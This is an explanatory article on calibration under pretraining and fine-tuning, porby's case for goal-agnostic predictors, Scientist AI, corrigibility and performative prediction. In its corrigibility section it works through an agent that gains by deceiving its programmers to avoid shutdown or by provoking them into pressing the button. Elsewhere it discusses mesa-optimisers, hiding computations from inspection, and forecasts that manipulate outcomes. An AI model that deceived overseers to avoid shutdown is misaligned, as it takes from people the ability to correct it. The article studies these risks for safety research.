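# Predictive training as the main force on a model's behaviour, and what fine-tuning does to calibration

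## Predictive loss, calibration and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, they have it predict enormous amounts of existing text and adjust it wherever its probabilities were off. In fine-tuning, they train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Pretraining fairly reliably produces calibrated probabilities, which match how often things turn out to be true. Fine-tuning often uses a different training signal and can undo this calibration. This matters in practice because readers have no warning when a confident answer is wrong. It also matters to a theoretical debate in AI safety, where some writers hope that a system shaped only by prediction would have no goals of its own, however capable it became.

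### Predictive loss

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the model's probability for the whole is a product of next-token predictions, each of which depends on everything before it:

$$P_\theta(x)=P_\theta(x_1)\cdot P_\theta(x_2\mid x_1)\cdot P_\theta(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\cdots P_\theta(x_T\mid x_{<T}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $x_{<t}$ is short for all the tokens before the $t$-th. Pretraining looks for the parameters that minimise the following quantity, in the notation of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

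$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the body of training text. Each term is the predictive loss on one token: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that had probability 1/2 costs 0.69 nats (the nat is the unit one gets with natural logarithms), a token that had probability 1/100 costs 4.6, and a token that the model was certain of costs nothing.

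Most contexts have no single correct continuation, so the interesting quantity is the expected loss. Fix one context, let $q(y)$ be the true probability that token $y$ comes next there, and let $p(y)$ be the model's probability. Adding and subtracting $\log q(y)$ inside the sum gives

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)\;=\;\underbrace{-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)}_{\text{entropy } H(q)}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{divergence } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

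The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is given that context, and no model can lower it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is never negative, because $\log z\le z-1$, with equality only at $z=1$. This gives $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum q\log(p/q)\le\sum q\,(p/q-1)\le 0$, and equality requires $p=q$ everywhere. The expected loss is therefore lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

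Suppose one of two tokens must follow, and the first follows 60% of the time but the model assigns it 70%. The expected loss is $-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696$ nats. A model that assigned 60% would have a loss of 0.673, and the difference of about 0.023 is the KL divergence. This penalty is small, and near the optimum it shrinks with the square of the error, so a one-point error adds only about 0.0002 nats. But a grossly overconfident model that assigned 99% would have an expected loss of 1.85 nats.

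This works without anyone knowing the 60% figure, because the training text contains the two continuations in roughly that proportion, and any adjustment that moves the model's probability from 70% towards 60% lowers its average loss. In this sense, predictive loss penalises every systematic error in a model's probabilities, though sometimes very lightly.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a way of scoring weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Brier's own rule, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), is strictly proper.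 In the example above, it gives an expected penalty of 0.25 for the forecast of 70% and 0.24 for the forecast of 60%. The expected penalty under any proper scoring rule splits into an entropy and a divergence, as it does for log loss.

A rule that scores the forecaster by the probability placed on the actual outcome, without taking the logarithm, lacks this property. If the forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance, the expected score for a forecast $p$ is $0.6p+0.4(1-p)$. This is highest at $p=1$, so the forecaster expects a higher score from claiming certainty (0.60) than from honestly reporting 60% (0.52).

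The guarantee concerns expected loss, but training minimises loss on a finite sample. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that a 110-layer image classifier had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while a 5-layer network designed in 1998 had an average confidence close to its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by raising its confidence, and the inflated confidence carries over to new images. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on those images got worse. That network passed over a small data set hundreds of times. Pretraining on trillions of tokens is very different from this, but fine-tuning on a few thousand examples may be closer to it.

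### Calibration and how to measure it

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities agree with frequencies: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$\Pr(\hat Y=Y\mid\hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p\in[0,1],$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat P$ the predictor's confidence. No finite set of answers can settle whether this holds at every value of $p$, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Take an invented test of 200 questions:

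| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 36 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so that a calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Here the top bin falls below the line, which means overconfidence, and the bottom bin lies above it, which means underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

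$$\mathrm{ECE}=\tfrac{100}{200}(0.1)+\tfrac{60}{200}(0)+\tfrac{40}{200}(0.1)=0.07.$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is a perfect score. The score depends on the choice of bin boundaries, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that papers seldom justify that choice. ECEs from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

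A model can also be well calibrated without being accurate or informative. The invented model got 132 of 200 questions right, or 66%. If it had given 66% confidence to every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used that confidence to tell a good answer from a bad one. Weather forecasters know this problem well, because a forecast that always gives the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated but nearly useless.

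Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that any strictly proper score accounts for both qualities. The expected penalty equals the uncertainty of the outcome, minus a term for resolution (how far the true frequencies differ between one forecast and another), plus a term for miscalibration. For the model in the table above, the Brier score is $0.224-0.024+0.007=0.207$. The constant forecast of 66% has neither miscalibration nor resolution, so it scores 0.224. It therefore has a better ECE than the model but a worse Brier score, because the model is informative and only slightly miscalibrated. Correcting the model's confidences without changing its answers would lower its score to 0.200.

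Log loss splits in the same way. Miscalibration is part of the loss that pretraining minimises, so a model that removes it lowers its loss even if it learns no new facts. But loss can also fall while calibration gets worse, if resolution improves enough to outweigh the change.

### Token, semantic and verbalised confidence

One measure of a language model's confidence is token confidence, the probability that the model gives to an answer token, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test. Predictive loss acts directly on this probability, and the measure works well when a single token expresses the whole answer.

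Measuring a model's confidence by the probability of a single string works less well for open questions, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that may name the capital of France as "Paris", as "It's Paris" or in a full sentence. If those three wordings have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, no single string has a probability above 0.4, although the model gives the same answer 80% of the time. Semantic confidence counts all wordings of an answer together. To estimate it, researchers sample many answers to the same question (Nakkiran and colleagues take 50), group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group. The model is semantically calibrated if this share matches how often the most common answer is right. For example, among questions where the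 share is 70%, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time.

Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model writes in its answer, as in "I am 80% sure". The people and programs that use a model mostly see only its text, so this is often the only figure they have. The definition of predictive loss does not tie verbalised confidence to the other two. Pretraining rewards the model for giving the words "80% sure" the probability they have in human writing, as it does for any other tokens.

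*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports on a model whose token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence did. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. It reached an accuracy of 63%. The paper measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The stated confidence scored 0.50, no better than chance, while the average probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.72.

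So the token probabilities contained information about correctness that the stated figures lacked. But neither was calibrated: the ECE was 0.36 for the token probabilities and 0.37 for the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues attribute the inflated token probabilities to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. That reasoning usually determines the answer, so the remaining tokens are easy to predict. A finding that a training method "ruins calibration" therefore means little unless we know which confidence the experimenters measured, and at what point in the answer.

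### The stages of training

Pretraining applies predictive loss to trillions of tokens. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, note that this amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the distribution of the training text and that of the model. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering a user. Lambert prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. A fine-tuned model, Tülu 3 405B, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

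Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same predictive loss, now applied to each token of example answers. After SFT, the model is still a predictor in the mathematical sense, but it predicts what the writers of the examples would say. Its probabilities can be only as well calibrated as that data allows.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the loss. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which answer is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to score answers accordingly. The language model then generates answers of its own, and training adjusts it to maximise

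$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model under training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty resembles predictive loss but does not compare the model with any text. It holds the model near its earlier predictions, good or bad.

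Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It fits which of two answers people preferred, rather than which token came next. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is used in domains such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Some developers keep a KL penalty in RLVR, but Damani and colleagues left it out.

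Wang and colleagues describe all these methods as updates that raise or lower the log-probability of tokens, each with a certain weight. The methods differ in where the tokens come from and how they are weighted. In pretraining and SFT, the tokens come from a fixed body of text and all have weight 1. In RLHF, they come from the model's own answers, and the weight is the reward minus the penalty. In a hybrid method, often called rejection sampling, developers sample answers from the model, discard those that are wrong or score badly, and apply predictive loss to the rest, so the reward determines which text the model learns to predict.

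Actual training recipes combine these methods. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the early pattern, went through SFT on about 10,000 examples and then RLHF. By Lambert's account, Tülu 3 had SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs and RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 went from a small round of SFT to large-scale RLVR, back to SFT on some 800,000 mostly self-generated and filtered answers, and then to a last round of reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward. "Fine-tuned" models can therefore have quite different training histories, and attributing a change in calibration to one stage requires measurements from before and after that stage.

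Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none, though they present this as an illustration and not a full survey. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 was the exception, and it recorded a loss of calibration after fine-tuning.

Two disputes follow from this background. One is whether predictive loss can remain the main influence on a very capable model, so that prediction still explains its behaviour, rather than goals it acquired during training. The other is whether fine-tuning inherently worsens calibration, or whether the damage comes from particular rewards and methods that developers could replace.

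## The case that a capable model can remain a predictor

In the 2010s, writers on AI safety sorted imagined AIs into a few types. An agent would pursue a goal such as stopping global warming without further instructions, a genie would carry out one order and wait for the next, and an oracle would only answer questions. *Janus' Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts how the pseudonymous author janus argued in "Simulators", published in September 2022, that language models like GPT fit none of these types. janus compared them to a law of physics. The same law moves a rock and a person with plans, but the law does not have the person's plans. A language model can likewise write the lines of both a swindler and his victim. janus called the model the simulator and the characters in its text simulacra.

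porby, another pseudonymous writer, turned this idea into an argument about safety in a series of forum posts. porby (2023), in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, makes a conditional claim: if a model stays tightly shaped by predictive loss while developers optimise it to an extreme degree, they will have a very capable system with no goals of its own. The post won an honourable mention in a contest on corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's openness to correction), although porby admits that it dodges the problem as the contest framed it. It gives no mathematical bound on what a very capable predictor would do. The case rests on the direction in which predictive training pushes a model.

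### The ideal predictor

porby reserves the word "predictor" for a model whose operation is equivalent to a Bayesian update on its input. The model treats the text so far as evidence about where the text came from, and weights its predictions accordingly:

$$P(y\mid c)=\sum_h P(h\mid c)\,P(y\mid h,c).$$

Here $c$ is the input, $y$ is a possible next token and each $h$ is a hypothesis about the source of the text. Suppose a chess record comes from a beginner with probability 0.8 and from a master with probability 0.2. In the current position, a beginner would find a certain strong move 10% of the time and a master 60% of the time. The predictor gives the move a probability of $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=20\%$. If strong earlier moves make the player 95% likely to be a master, the same sum gives 57.5%. The probability rose because the evidence about the player changed, and the calculation does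 not include whether the move wins the game. No real network writes out this sum, but predictive loss rewards outputs that agree with it.

An ideal predictor's outputs contain no systematic errors. This is stricter than having an ECE of zero, because errors in different contexts can cancel out in the ECE, and even a constant forecast can score zero. A model could in principle favour some outcome through such errors. porby's argument therefore depends on the model being right in each context, and good average calibration is only partial evidence of that.

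### Broad and dense constraints

porby's *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* (2023) starts from how little freedom predictive loss allows. The loss covers a huge range of texts and scores every output as soon as the model produces it. A training text of a thousand tokens gives the model a thousand corrections. In RLVR, a thousand-token answer usually earns a single number at the end, whatever route led to it.

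porby's *FAQ* (2023) illustrates the difference with a simulated two-legged figure that has to learn to move along a track. Under a sparse reward, the figure gets 100 points if it ever passes the 100 mark and nothing otherwise. Training might settle on flopping like a fish, or on exploiting a bug in the simulation software that launches the figure sideways. Under a dense reward, every movement also earns or loses points for its resemblance to recorded human motion, its use of energy and the parts of the body that touch the ground. Few strategies unlike walking will score well. The dense reward is also easier to learn from, because under the sparse one a figure that never passes the 100 mark gets no information about how to do better. porby takes this as a reason to expect that constraint and capability will often go together.

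A commenter on the earlier post objected that "reward" and "utility" are misleading words for a predictor's loss, since they normally apply to outcomes in the world. porby replied that predictive loss and reward do not differ in kind. Developers who use reinforcement learning often add intermediate rewards, and with enough of them they could reproduce the adjustments that predictive loss makes. On this view, how tightly a training signal constrains the model matters more than whether the training is called "reinforcement learning".

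No number of constraints guarantees that training finds a model without goals. porby claims that as constraints are added, fewer sets of goals remain compatible with the training signal, and those that remain respect more of the constraints. He accepts that the constraints are weaker for inputs unlike anything in the training text.

### What it would cost to act for a later goal

A model that pursued a distant goal through its text would have to shift some of its outputs towards that goal. In pretraining, every such shift has a price. Let $q_t$ be the true distribution of the token at position $t$ and $p_t$ the distribution that the model outputs there. By the decomposition of log loss into entropy and divergence, the expected loss on a text is

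$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[H(q_t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)\big].$$

The contexts come from the training text and don't depend on the model's earlier predictions. If the model moves $p_t$ away from $q_t$, the loss term for position $t$ goes up and no other term goes down to compensate.

Suppose that at some point in a text, token A and token B are each the next token half of the time. After A, the next token is always the same. After B, eight tokens are equally likely. A system that sought easy predictions would prefer A. But if a model in pretraining gave A a probability of 90% instead of 50%, its expected loss at that point would rise from 0.69 to 1.20 nats, because half of the texts would still continue with B.

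Now suppose that developers use reinforcement learning, let the system's own choice between A and B determine how the text continues, and give it a point for correctly guessing the token after that choice. It earns 0.56 points on average if it chooses A half the time and 0.91 if it chooses A 90% of the time, so steering the text towards A increases its reward. In the *FAQ*, porby draws the same contrast between a system that desires to predict well, which would sacrifice one prediction for the sake of later ones, and a system that is simply the machinery of a good predictor. Pretraining penalises the sacrifice, whereas a reward for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode can encourage it.

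This argument is stronger for a model's outputs than for its internal workings. Most language models are transformers, in which the computation at token 64 can use intermediate results from token 32. Training can therefore shape the computation at token 32 partly to help later predictions, which may make the prediction at token 32 somewhat worse. porby raises this himself in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*. He thinks it has not biased the outputs of GPT-like models towards any goal, but he offers no measurement and says closer testing might prove him wrong.

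Log loss barely penalises small errors, so training would do little to correct a slight bias towards some goal if the bias appeared only in rare contexts.

### Predicting a chess player without wanting to win

porby distinguishes model-level goals, which the model itself pursues, from trajectory-level goals, which belong to a character or agent in the text it generates. This distinction answers the most natural objection, that language models plainly do produce goal-directed text. A good predictor outputs strong moves aimed at checkmate when given the record of a strong chess player, but outputs blunders when given the record of a beginner. A model with its own goal of winning would have no reason to output blunders. The aim of winning is part of the pattern the model predicts, and whether it appears depends on the input.

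The *FAQ* explains why training should produce this arrangement. Suppose a model learns from games of chess and of antichess, a variant in which the players try to lose their pieces. If the model applies a preference for losing pieces to ordinary chess, it predicts badly and training weakens the preference in that context. In antichess the same preference improves predictions, so training strengthens it there, and the preference becomes conditional on the game. The training data could also include go, players at every level of skill, ordinary human writing, computer programs and records of physical experiments. Any preference that the model held regardless of its input would then spoil predictions somewhere, and the set of preferences shared by all these sources shrinks towards nothing.

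porby calls the result goal agnosticism and defines it by two conditions:

- Nobody could accurately describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the world outside its outputs.
- A random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction.

The second condition is needed because the first is too easy to satisfy. porby imagines a machine with a switch that selects either a program that does nothing or a program that seeks the worst possible outcomes. The combined machine has no unconditional preferences, but it is not safe. A model trained on a wide range of text is more like a switch with $10^{500}$ positions, only one of which selects the malicious program. The number is only illustrative.

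Goal agnosticism therefore depends on the breadth of the training text as well as on the loss. porby says that a model trained to predict one particular human perfectly would not be goal agnostic, because humans have preferences about the world. He is less sure about a model trained only on the outputs of a predictor prompted to play strong chess. He thinks it would probably imitate good play without becoming an obsessive maximiser, but its behaviour outside chess would be much less constrained. The same uncertainty applies to supervised fine-tuning, because it uses the pretraining loss on a much narrower set of texts.

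porby argues that how a system chooses its chess moves matters because two systems can make the same moves and still behave very differently elsewhere. A computer of unlimited power that searched for whatever actions minimise its chance of losing to a human would win at chess, but nothing would confine its search to the chessboard, and it would arrive at ruinous actions by default. An ideal predictor could output the same actions, but only if someone prompted it to.

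porby sees a further advantage for researchers who try to read a network's internal computations. A system with hidden aims would have reason to disguise those computations. A predictor would have no such reason, even while it was predicting the words of a liar, so a researcher could hope to find the lie by inspecting the network. This holds only if developers never train directly on what such inspections reveal. Otherwise training itself could teach the network to look innocent.

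### Nothing to gain from maximising harder

Some safety researchers worry that optimisation will turn a system with inconsistent preferences into one that consistently pursues some goal. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap until it has its original item back and less money. An agent that made its preferences consistent would avoid such losses. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function.

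A language model looks like a prime candidate for tidying up, since it will write about one character who makes a fortune and another who squanders it. In *One path to coherence* (2023), porby argues that this is inconsistent only on the assumption that the model has preferences about money. An ideal predictor's behaviour does maximise a utility function, but one that concerns only its own outputs given its inputs. One could write it as

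$$U(p\mid c)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_c\,\|\,p),$$

where $q_c$ is the correct distribution for input $c$. The highest possible value is zero, and the ideal predictor reaches it as soon as it outputs $q_c$. More money, more computers or a longer existence could not raise it any further. A real model falls short of zero and might in principle predict better with more computing power. To go and seek that power, however, it would need a desire to predict well, which is the trait that pretraining penalises when it distorts an output.

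Formulas of this kind prove less than they seem to, because one can write a utility function over outputs for any system, including a dangerous one. porby grants this, but he also requires that the system be hard to describe as an agent with unconditional preferences about the world.

He then considers a model that is almost an ideal predictor. It already has an enormous number of preferences that depend on the input, and it would have to override many of them to acquire a fixed preference about the world. Making its remaining stray preference depend on the input too would change very little. If the process that makes the model more consistent favours simple changes, as porby believes most such processes do, the model should move closer to the ideal.

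Competition between systems could still undo this. In a population of AI systems, those that conserve resources and protect themselves will tend to outlast those that do not. A goal-agnostic system is attractive because it makes no effort to preserve itself, but porby concedes that selection would therefore work against it. Even if a network remained a perfect predictor, people could build it into larger programs, and competition could favour the more aggressive ones.

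### The five requirements for corrigibility

The problem that porby's contest entry addressed goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give a rational agent an incentive to resist. Its test case is an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button, and otherwise maximise $U_N$, the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to specify their goals.

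An agent that gets some utility $c$ for shutting down on command can still have an incentive to manipulate its programmers. Suppose that finishing its task is worth 10, and that the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. The agent can lower that probability to 0.1 by deceiving them, but this reduces the value of finishing the task to 9. Its expected utility is $5+0.5c$ if it is honest and $8.1+0.1c$ if it deceives them, so it does better by deceiving them when $c$ is below 7.75. If $c$ is above 10.25, it does better by provoking them into pressing the button with probability 0.9, even if this also reduces the task's value to 9. Soares and colleagues prove that both kinds of threshold exist in their general model. A careful choice of $c$ removes both incentives in simple cases, but they found no proposal that demonstrably met all five of their requirements.

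| Requirement | Ideal predictor |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down when someone presses the button | Only through the surrounding software |
| 2. Have no incentive to prevent a press | Meets it |
| 3. Have no incentive to cause a press | Meets it |
| 4. Create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | No built-in guarantee; the operators must secure it |
| 5. Otherwise maximise $U_N$ | Abandons it |

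The second and third requirements follow from the ideal. A predictor's utility depends only on the next output distribution, so the state of the button has no value for it, and any attempt to influence a press through its text would distort some prediction. porby says the first three requirements are trivially satisfied, but his explanation of the first relies on something outside the model. An ideal predictor has no preference for shutting down, but the ordinary software that runs it can stop. If people have used the predictor to set up dangerous machinery, a safe shutdown will take more steps, and they will have to get those steps from the predictor as they would any other useful output.

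The fourth requirement is that the predictor has no preference for or against creating other agents. porby adds that a language model in effect creates a new agent with every token, because each output becomes part of the input for the next. The simulated character can drift over a long text, and his example is a professional question-answering service that turns into an obsessive stalker. He hopes to counter the drift by conditioning the model with special tokens in its input and having other predictors monitor its outputs.

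porby regards the failure to meet the fifth requirement as an advantage, since a strong maximiser will exploit any mistake in $U_N$. But much of the original difficulty came from that requirement. A rock has no incentive to interfere with its off switch either, and porby himself uses a rock to make the point that safety without capability is useless. By giving up the fifth requirement, he exchanges the problem of writing a safe utility function for that of asking a predictor for the right text. He thinks the new problem is easier because a bad request to a predictor usually produces a bad answer, which people can notice and correct. The 2015 paper also hoped for something more active, namely a system that would repair a broken safety measure or at least report it. An ideal predictor would do neither unless its input or the surrounding software brought it about.

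### How Scientist AI differs

Yoshua Bengio shares porby's hope for a powerful predictor without goals but wants to build it differently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. The paper describes an agent as having intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI's design keeps the intelligence, greatly reduces the affordances and is meant to eliminate the goal-directedness. The system may output only its best estimate of a conditional probability, so it cannot choose an answer for its effects. Bengio and colleagues would use it to speed up science, to act as a guardrail for less trustworthy AI systems and to help researchers build smarter systems safely.

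*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out the design in mathematical terms. The Predictor starts from a prior $P_0$ over which statements are true and updates it on a data set $D_n$ of $n$ examples. Its target is the posterior

$$P_n(\cdot)=P_0(\cdot\mid D_n),$$

and when someone asks about $y$ in context $x$, it returns an estimate of $P_n(y\mid x)$. The paper calls such a system honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, meaning that the prior, the type of model and the data fix its answers and the consequences of an answer play no part. It argues separately for the accuracy of the predictions and for the safety of the outputs. Both arguments are only semi-formal, and both depend on how closely a trained network approximates the posterior.

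Scientist AI differs from porby's route mainly in what it predicts. A base model estimates how likely a sentence is to appear next in a text, while Scientist AI estimates how likely a statement is to be true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. Scientist AI's training data would present this as evidence that the company made the declaration, and the Predictor would separately estimate whether the product is safe. The paper calls this epistemic contextualisation. A base model trained on many such declarations would mainly learn how companies talk about their products. Scientist AI is meant to avoid imitating the biases and implicit drives in human writing, whereas porby accepts that a predictor will reproduce them at the trajectory level and relies on choosing its input well.

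The same paper describes "consequence-invariant training", which is supposed to remove any incentive for the Predictor to manipulate people or gain influence in pursuit of a preferred outcome. porby expects ordinary pretraining to do much of this already, since the model's predictions do not change a fixed body of text. His approach can therefore start from existing models, while Scientist AI needs specially prepared data and a new training procedure. Scientist AI also does not eliminate agents. In the paper's example, a separate agentic program proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the consequences of installing it.

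### What the view concedes

An ideal predictor can still output a plan that would kill everyone who followed it. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* accepts that the result would be as catastrophic as if a conventional reinforcement-learning agent had output the same plan. But porby thinks a predictor is less likely to produce such a plan, because getting one by accident would take a series of bad decisions, whereas a strong maximiser with a slightly wrong goal would tend towards one by default.

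In the *FAQ*, porby writes that goal agnosticism by itself does nothing to stop misuse, and that the core capabilities of a strong goal-agnostic system would be riskier than nuclear weapons. In the comments below it, he put his probability of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of that to misuse. He thought there was about a 70% chance that some roughly goal-agnostic designs can provide strongly superhuman capability in a usable form. These are one person's guesses from 2023, but they show that even the main advocate of goal agnosticism saw it as a partial solution.

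A model that predicts people is also not far from one that acts in the world. A commenter on *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* imagined a model that imitates a committee of ten clever people who confer at a thousand times human speed, with access to the internet and a workshop for improving their own AI. Nothing would ensure that this committee was friendly. porby agreed, and said that even a predictor with no hidden aims could lead to disaster in relatively few steps. Another commenter, on the *FAQ*, raised the possibility of an accident in which a system with no stake in the outcome takes some vast and irreversible action without checking the consequences carefully enough. porby counts such accidents as human misuse, because people would have failed to condition the system to be cautious.

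On this view, goal agnosticism may not survive every kind of fine-tuning. In 2023, porby suspected that RLHF had moved GPT-4 and Claude 2 slightly away from the ideal, though he considered GPT-4's loss of calibration a strange side effect rather than proof that the model had acquired goals. He worried more about heavy reinforcement learning with a distant, sparse reward, because nobody could tell which goals a model would learn from it. Large-scale RLVR, as used in recipes like DeepSeek R1's, is closer to that case than the RLHF of 2023 was.

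porby proposed tests for model-level goals but had no results to report, and he expected that finding none in small models would prove little about large ones. He also named two ways in which even pure predictive training might fall short of the ideal. A model may have to make reflective predictions, which can influence the very thing they predict, and training may produce a mesa-optimiser, an optimisation process inside the network with an aim of its own.

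## The case that predictive loss leaves too much undetermined

Some predictions influence the outcome they predict. A newspaper's forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can lead depositors to withdraw their money and help cause the failure. porby calls such predictions reflective, and the machine-learning literature calls them performative. They complicate the hope that a capable model could remain a pure predictor, because several different forecasts may each prove correct if issued, and accuracy alone then gives no reason to output one rather than another. Critics say predictive loss also leaves undetermined how a predictor would treat inputs unlike its training data, and what it would write if it judged that a text's author was probably another AI.

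### Forecasts that change the outcome

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank run as their example. A newspaper publishes an AI's forecast $p$ of the probability of a run, readers react, and the true probability becomes $f(p)$. The forecast is a fixed point if $f(p)=p$, which means that it is still right after publication. Their version has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Moving these to 5%, 50% and 95% makes the arithmetic symmetrical:

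$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.05)(p-0.5)(p-0.95).$$

If the newspaper publishes 30%, some depositors feel reassured and the true probability falls to 25%. If it publishes 70%, the probability rises to 75%. The last column below gives the expected log loss after readers react.

| Published forecast | True probability afterwards | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 0.18 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 |
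| 30% | 25% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.20 |
| 98% | 96% | 0.18 |

The forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% are all perfectly calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer one. Their expected log loss differs, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict than a coin toss. A predictor that accounted for its own influence and minimised its loss would avoid the 50% forecast, but reassuring the depositors and starting a panic would give it the same expected loss.

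It would also be slightly dishonest. Write $L$ for the expected loss in the last column. Its derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{dL}{dp}=\underbrace{\frac{p-f(p)}{p(1-p)}}_{\text{accuracy}}+\underbrace{f'(p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}_{\text{influence}}.$$

At the 5% fixed point, the accuracy term is zero, but the influence term is about 1.2. Lowering the forecast slightly therefore barely reduces accuracy and makes the outcome more predictable. The two terms balance at a forecast of about 2%, when the true probability is 4%, so log loss gives the best score to a forecast that is half the true probability, even though it is a proper scoring rule.

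Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how the world responds to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, whichever smooth and strictly proper scoring rule one uses. They simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, scoring forecasts with a rule equivalent to Brier's. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution (in Euclidean distance), and errors of more than 5–10% were common.

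Changing the scoring rule helps only in the simplest case, yes-or-no forecasts. For these, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error as small as one likes, but the rules must make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, and they still favour the highest or lowest fixed point. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every world with a given sensitivity to forecasts. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) had already shown that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in his model of yes-or-no forecasts.

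The classical theory avoided all this by assuming that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event, as McCarthy states outright in a 1956 paper. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) observes that most work on scoring rules still relies on that assumption.

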